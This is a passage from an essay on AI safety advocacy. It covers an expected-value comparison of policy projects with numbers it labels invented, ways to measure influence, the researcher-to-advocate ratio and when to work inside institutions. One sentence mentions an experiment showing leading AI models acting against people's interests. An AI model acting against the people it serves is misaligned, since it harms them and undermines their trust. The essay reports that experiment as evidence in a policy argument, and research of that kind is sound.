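The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a charity wants AI developers to let independent experts test their models. It has $500,000, enough for one of three projects: a campaign for a statute, an expert's seat on a standards committee, or technical help for an agency that is writing guidance. A statute that binds every leading developer would do 100 units of good a year. The standard and the guidance would each do 10, because developers could ignore them.

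| Project | Added chance of success | Benefit per year | Years in force | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute campaign | 1% | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Standards seat | 10% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Agency guidance | 20% | 10 | 2 | 4 |

The expected benefit is the other three numbers multiplied together. The budgets are equal, so cost doesn't affect the ranking. The statute campaign ranks first even though there is a 99% chance that the charity's money would not affect whether the law passes.

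The campaign's lead depends heavily on how long the law lasts. Laws that narrowly pass often survive for decades, but AI laws may not. If this one lasted five years, the campaign would score 1% × 100 × 5 = 5, the same as the standards seat. The lead would also disappear if the charity's money raised the law's chances by only a quarter of a percentage point instead of a full point, and even an experienced lobbyist would struggle to tell those two figures apart.

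The campaign could also backfire. Suppose it adds a 0.5% chance of a law that does as much harm as the campaign's success would do good, such as a weak federal statute that overrides stronger state ones. The expected harm is 0.5% × 100 × 20 = 10, which halves the campaign's score. It would still score higher than the other two projects, but by much less.

People who expect dangerous AI soon may care only about the next three years. If the statute and the standard each took two years to come into force, only one year of either would count, and each would score 1. Guidance ready within a year would keep its score of 4 and rank first. Two advocates can therefore agree about how politics works but choose different targets because they disagree about how fast AI will develop.

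### What the calculation leaves out

Each project can change the value of the others, which the table doesn't account for. Suppose the statute would require developers to follow the standard, raising the standard's benefit from 10 to 50 a year. The seat would be worth 10% × 50 × 5 = 25 if the statute passed and 5 if it didn't. If other groups' campaigns gave the statute a 30% chance of passing, the seat would be worth 11 on average, more than twice its score in the table. The EU's code of practice similarly gained influence from the binding duties behind it.

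An advocate should find out what other groups are doing before choosing where to act. A charity that can't afford a national campaign might do more good by working out the technical details of a law that larger groups are trying to pass.

A more basic problem is that the inputs are guesses. The Effective Institutions Project recommends using wide ranges instead of single numbers and treating the results as suggestive. It defends using numbers by citing forecasting experiments in which careful estimates can beat intuition even when a lot is uncertain. The person who worked on its drug agency case spent far more time researching what the agency does than producing the numbers, which suggests that the exercise is useful partly because it makes people do that research.

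An advocate can use the model by asking several people to estimate each input separately, then checking which disagreements change the ranking of the options. If the ranking depends on how long a law would last, the charity could, before spending the rest of its budget, pay a lawyer to study how easily Congress might override it.

Success can also do harm if the institution has bad aims. Lizka V (2021), in *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”*, an essay for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offers a rough formula:

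benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value alignment is how well an institution's aims match the public good. Suppose an agency scores 2 for its aims and 3 for its decisions, which multiply to a benefit of 6. Improving its decisions to 4 raises the benefit to 8. If its aims score −2, the same improvement increases the harm from 6 to 8. For example, a company that wanted to avoid safety rules could use better forecasting to find the ones officials were least likely to enforce.

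The Effective Institutions Project includes this danger in its list of risks, but Lizka V wants advocates to consider it from the start. They should either try to improve an institution's aims or help institutions whose aims are already good. Anyone who offers the same tools to every institution should explain why the good ones would gain more than the harmful ones.

An institution's aims can change after an advocate has helped to build it. The US AI Safety Institute was built under President Biden, but President Trump's officials later renamed it and gave it a different purpose. Advocates therefore need to consider who might control an institution in five years, as well as who runs it now.

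### How to tell whether advocacy mattered

Advocates can best measure their influence if they start before the campaign, by writing down what they expect the institution to do without them and how confident they are. If they wait until afterwards, they may convince themselves that a change was unlikely before they asked for it.

The next step is to compare drafts. If the hospital association in the earlier example asked an agency to define "discovery" as the first report of an incident, and the final rule does so, the association should check whether an earlier draft already contained the definition and whether anyone else suggested it. The comment probably made a difference if the wording is unusual, only the association proposed it, and the agency's explanation cites the association's data, but the association can claim much less credit if six companies asked for the same thing.

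Drafts can't show why an official changed the text, so advocates also need to trace the decision. Social scientists call this process tracing, which involves listing the possible explanations and looking for evidence that would fit only one. An email in which an official sends the association's data to the person drafting the rule would support the association's claim. A record of the White House demanding the same change a week earlier would count against it. Freedom of information requests can sometimes produce such records. Interviews with officials can also help, especially those who opposed the change and have no reason to flatter the advocate.

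The Zürich case provides unusually good evidence of influence. The city's draft didn't mention effectiveness until the version that followed the campaigner's meeting with the finance commission. EAF also had something to offer in return, which explains why the commission would agree. This account comes from the campaigner, but a researcher could check it against the city's drafts and minutes.

Inside work on AI is harder to assess because so much of it is private. Charbel, whose group CeSIA mostly does such work, counts how often official documents adopt its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials prefer to adopt ideas they already find acceptable. A high count could therefore mean that the advocate has changed its requests to suit the institution. CeSIA could reduce this problem by recording all its requests, including rejected ones, and noting in advance which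 it expects to be difficult.

Some of Charbel's claims are specific enough to test. For example, CeSIA says it added questions about whistleblower protection to the Hiroshima AI Process, a scheme started by the G7 in which AI companies publicly answer questions about their safety practices. A researcher could compare the old and new questionnaires and ask the officials responsible whose suggestion the change was.

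Advocates who block a bad proposal have the opposite problem, because the final text contains no evidence of their success. They need to keep the draft that included the proposal.

### Too many researchers?

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for strict AI safety laws, closed in 2025 after running out of money. In two years, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. A former employee later concluded that nobody really knew whether the work had made a difference.

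Before the centre closed, its director argued that donors were funding too much research and too little advocacy. The director used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. The count left out the centre's own staff of ten, but the ratio would still be about three to one if all of them were counted as advocates.

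The count is only a rough guide. The director decided who belonged in each group, had an interest in the result and didn't publish the list of names. The count also predates the 2026 midterms, when donors on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on politics, so the ratio may have changed.

Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show what the ratio should be. The director argues that the value of the whole effort equals the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so good ideas achieve nothing if nobody promotes them. If quality and power each grew in proportion to the number of staff working on each, an equal split would be best, and moving to it from the director's count would raise the product by about 48%.

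But the director wants more advocates than researchers, and the formula alone doesn't justify that. The case also depends on extra research adding little now because the best policies are already clear. This is plausible for whistleblower protection or incident reporting, which legislators have already written into law. It is less plausible for testing, where experts still disagree about what can be inferred about future models from a good result on today's.

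Research and advocacy also overlap. Charbel agrees that political will is scarcer than good ideas, but regularly shows policymakers an experiment on how leading AI models can act against people's interests. Without the researchers who ran it, Charbel would have a weaker case.

Donors hesitate to fund advocacy partly because a bad campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue, put a poor rule into law, or use up the time officials are willing to give the subject, whereas failed research usually wastes only money. US tax law also discourages donors, who can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't fund such groups at all.

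The centre's closure is only weak evidence that donors reject advocacy in general. A former employee acknowledged that it had hired too quickly, that it had internal disagreements about its direction, and that two members of the founding team left early. At least one large fund supported both the centre and other advocacy groups.

**Does advocacy create its own opposition?** Leicht argued that opponents of California's first AI bill learned to work together because of it. The centre's director replied that companies would fight any serious bill whenever it appeared, so waiting wouldn't help. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. Many of them worked on other issues, but they would notice a new AI bill in any year. This shows that the opposition was ready, but an advocate's tactics may still affect how hard it fights.

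Advocates can reduce some of the danger without giving up much, for example by finding sponsors in both parties. Other precautions sacrifice more of the benefit than they seem to. A clause that ends the law after five years would limit the damage from a bad law. In the worked example, it would cut the expected harm from 10 to 2.5, but also the expected benefit from 20 to 5. The statute campaign's score would then be 2.5, lower than that of either other project.

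### When to work from the inside

Charbel's case for inside work depends on how many people make the decision. In France, a handful of advisers to the president and ministers have most of the influence over AI policy, and much of the relevant law comes from the EU. Persuading those few people is more efficient than persuading hundreds of members of parliament. In Britain, the prime minister comes from parliament and needs its support, so ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers make more sense there.

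Advocates outside industry get few meetings with senior officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. One more civil society group in those meetings might therefore have more influence than one more signature on an open letter.

But access can disappear when a minister leaves. Because there are so few people to persuade, one clumsy advocate can also make them less willing to listen to every other group. An advocate who has annoyed one legislator can visit another, but a minister's office may have only one adviser on AI.

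Advocates who work inside institutions may also stop mentioning what worries them most. Charbel describes a joint submission by about ten civil society groups to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but their submission named no specific risk, because they hoped to start a conversation and feared that officials would dismiss a document about catastrophe. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. The other groups may have judged their audience correctly, but officials who read only the joint submission would not have learned what the groups feared.

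Working inside institutions is most promising when officials are willing to act but lack time or expertise. It is much less promising when they oppose the change, as the White House did when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. An advocate facing opposition needs a way to make it harder for officials to refuse, such as a court case, a vote or public pressure. Groups that start on the inside should decide early what would make them go public, and by what date, because access gets harder to give up the longer they have it.
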